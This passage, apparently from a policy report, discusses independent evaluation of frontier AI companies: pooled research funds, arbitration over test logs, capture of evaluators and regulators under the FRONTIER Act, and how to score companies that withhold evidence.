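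Under a pooled fund, the researcher would propose the question instead of running the test. Suppose the fund's committee has 30 working days to accept the proposal or give reasons for rejecting it. It accepts and hires an evaluator. Anthropic refuses to hand over the logs of its own tests, so the arbitrator orders the company to show them to the evaluator in a secure room. The researcher gets an answer without having to pay $47,000 for the test runs. However, the evaluator controls the design and might run a weaker test than the researcher wanted. The researcher also couldn't have appealed if the committee had rejected the proposal, because Kalkar and colleagues' arbitrator only hears disputes between evaluators and companies, though a right of appeal would be easy to add.

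### Capture and secrecy

Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluators who move in the same circles as AI companies' staff may share their view of which risks matter, and so could overlook the same risks even if nobody paid them to. Waiting periods before job moves would help with conflicts of interest over future jobs, but not with shared beliefs. Including people from other fields would be more useful, although they would need time to learn how the models work.

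Politicians can capture a regulator too. The FRONTIER Act would put licensing under an official appointed by the commerce secretary. The Commerce Department also promotes American products and imposed the June ban on Anthropic. An administration that disliked an evaluator's findings could look for a reason to revoke its licence. The bill limits this risk by listing the grounds for revocation. It also requires a yearly report to Congress on whether IVOs are independent of the AI industry, but not on whether they are independent of the government. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical forum post, points out that the bill creates the official's position in one line of its definitions, although the official would have to write most of the rules.

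Secrecy makes capture harder to spot. IVOs' reports to the government would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so the public would mostly see what the company published. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full findings to the company and the oversight body, and a shorter statement of the result and its limits to the public. The EU publishes a summary of each data request that regulators approve but isn't required to publish one for those they refuse, so outsiders would struggle to notice if regulators tended to refuse a particular kind of critic.

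Evaluators must also decide what to tell the public about a company that withholds evidence. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, writes in a forum post that if evaluators give a secretive company their best guess, the company benefits from hiding any practices that are worse than they expect. If they give it a bad score, the company can say that the evaluators don't know what is going on. AI Lab Watch, a website that rated AI companies, once marked Google down on security because it had disclosed little, and some staff at Google DeepMind therefore found the ratings less credible.

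Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators report that they had insufficient evidence. This is more honest than guessing, but a company that expected to fail would prefer such a report to a failing result. The report would discourage secrecy only if regulators and customers treated it as a failure.
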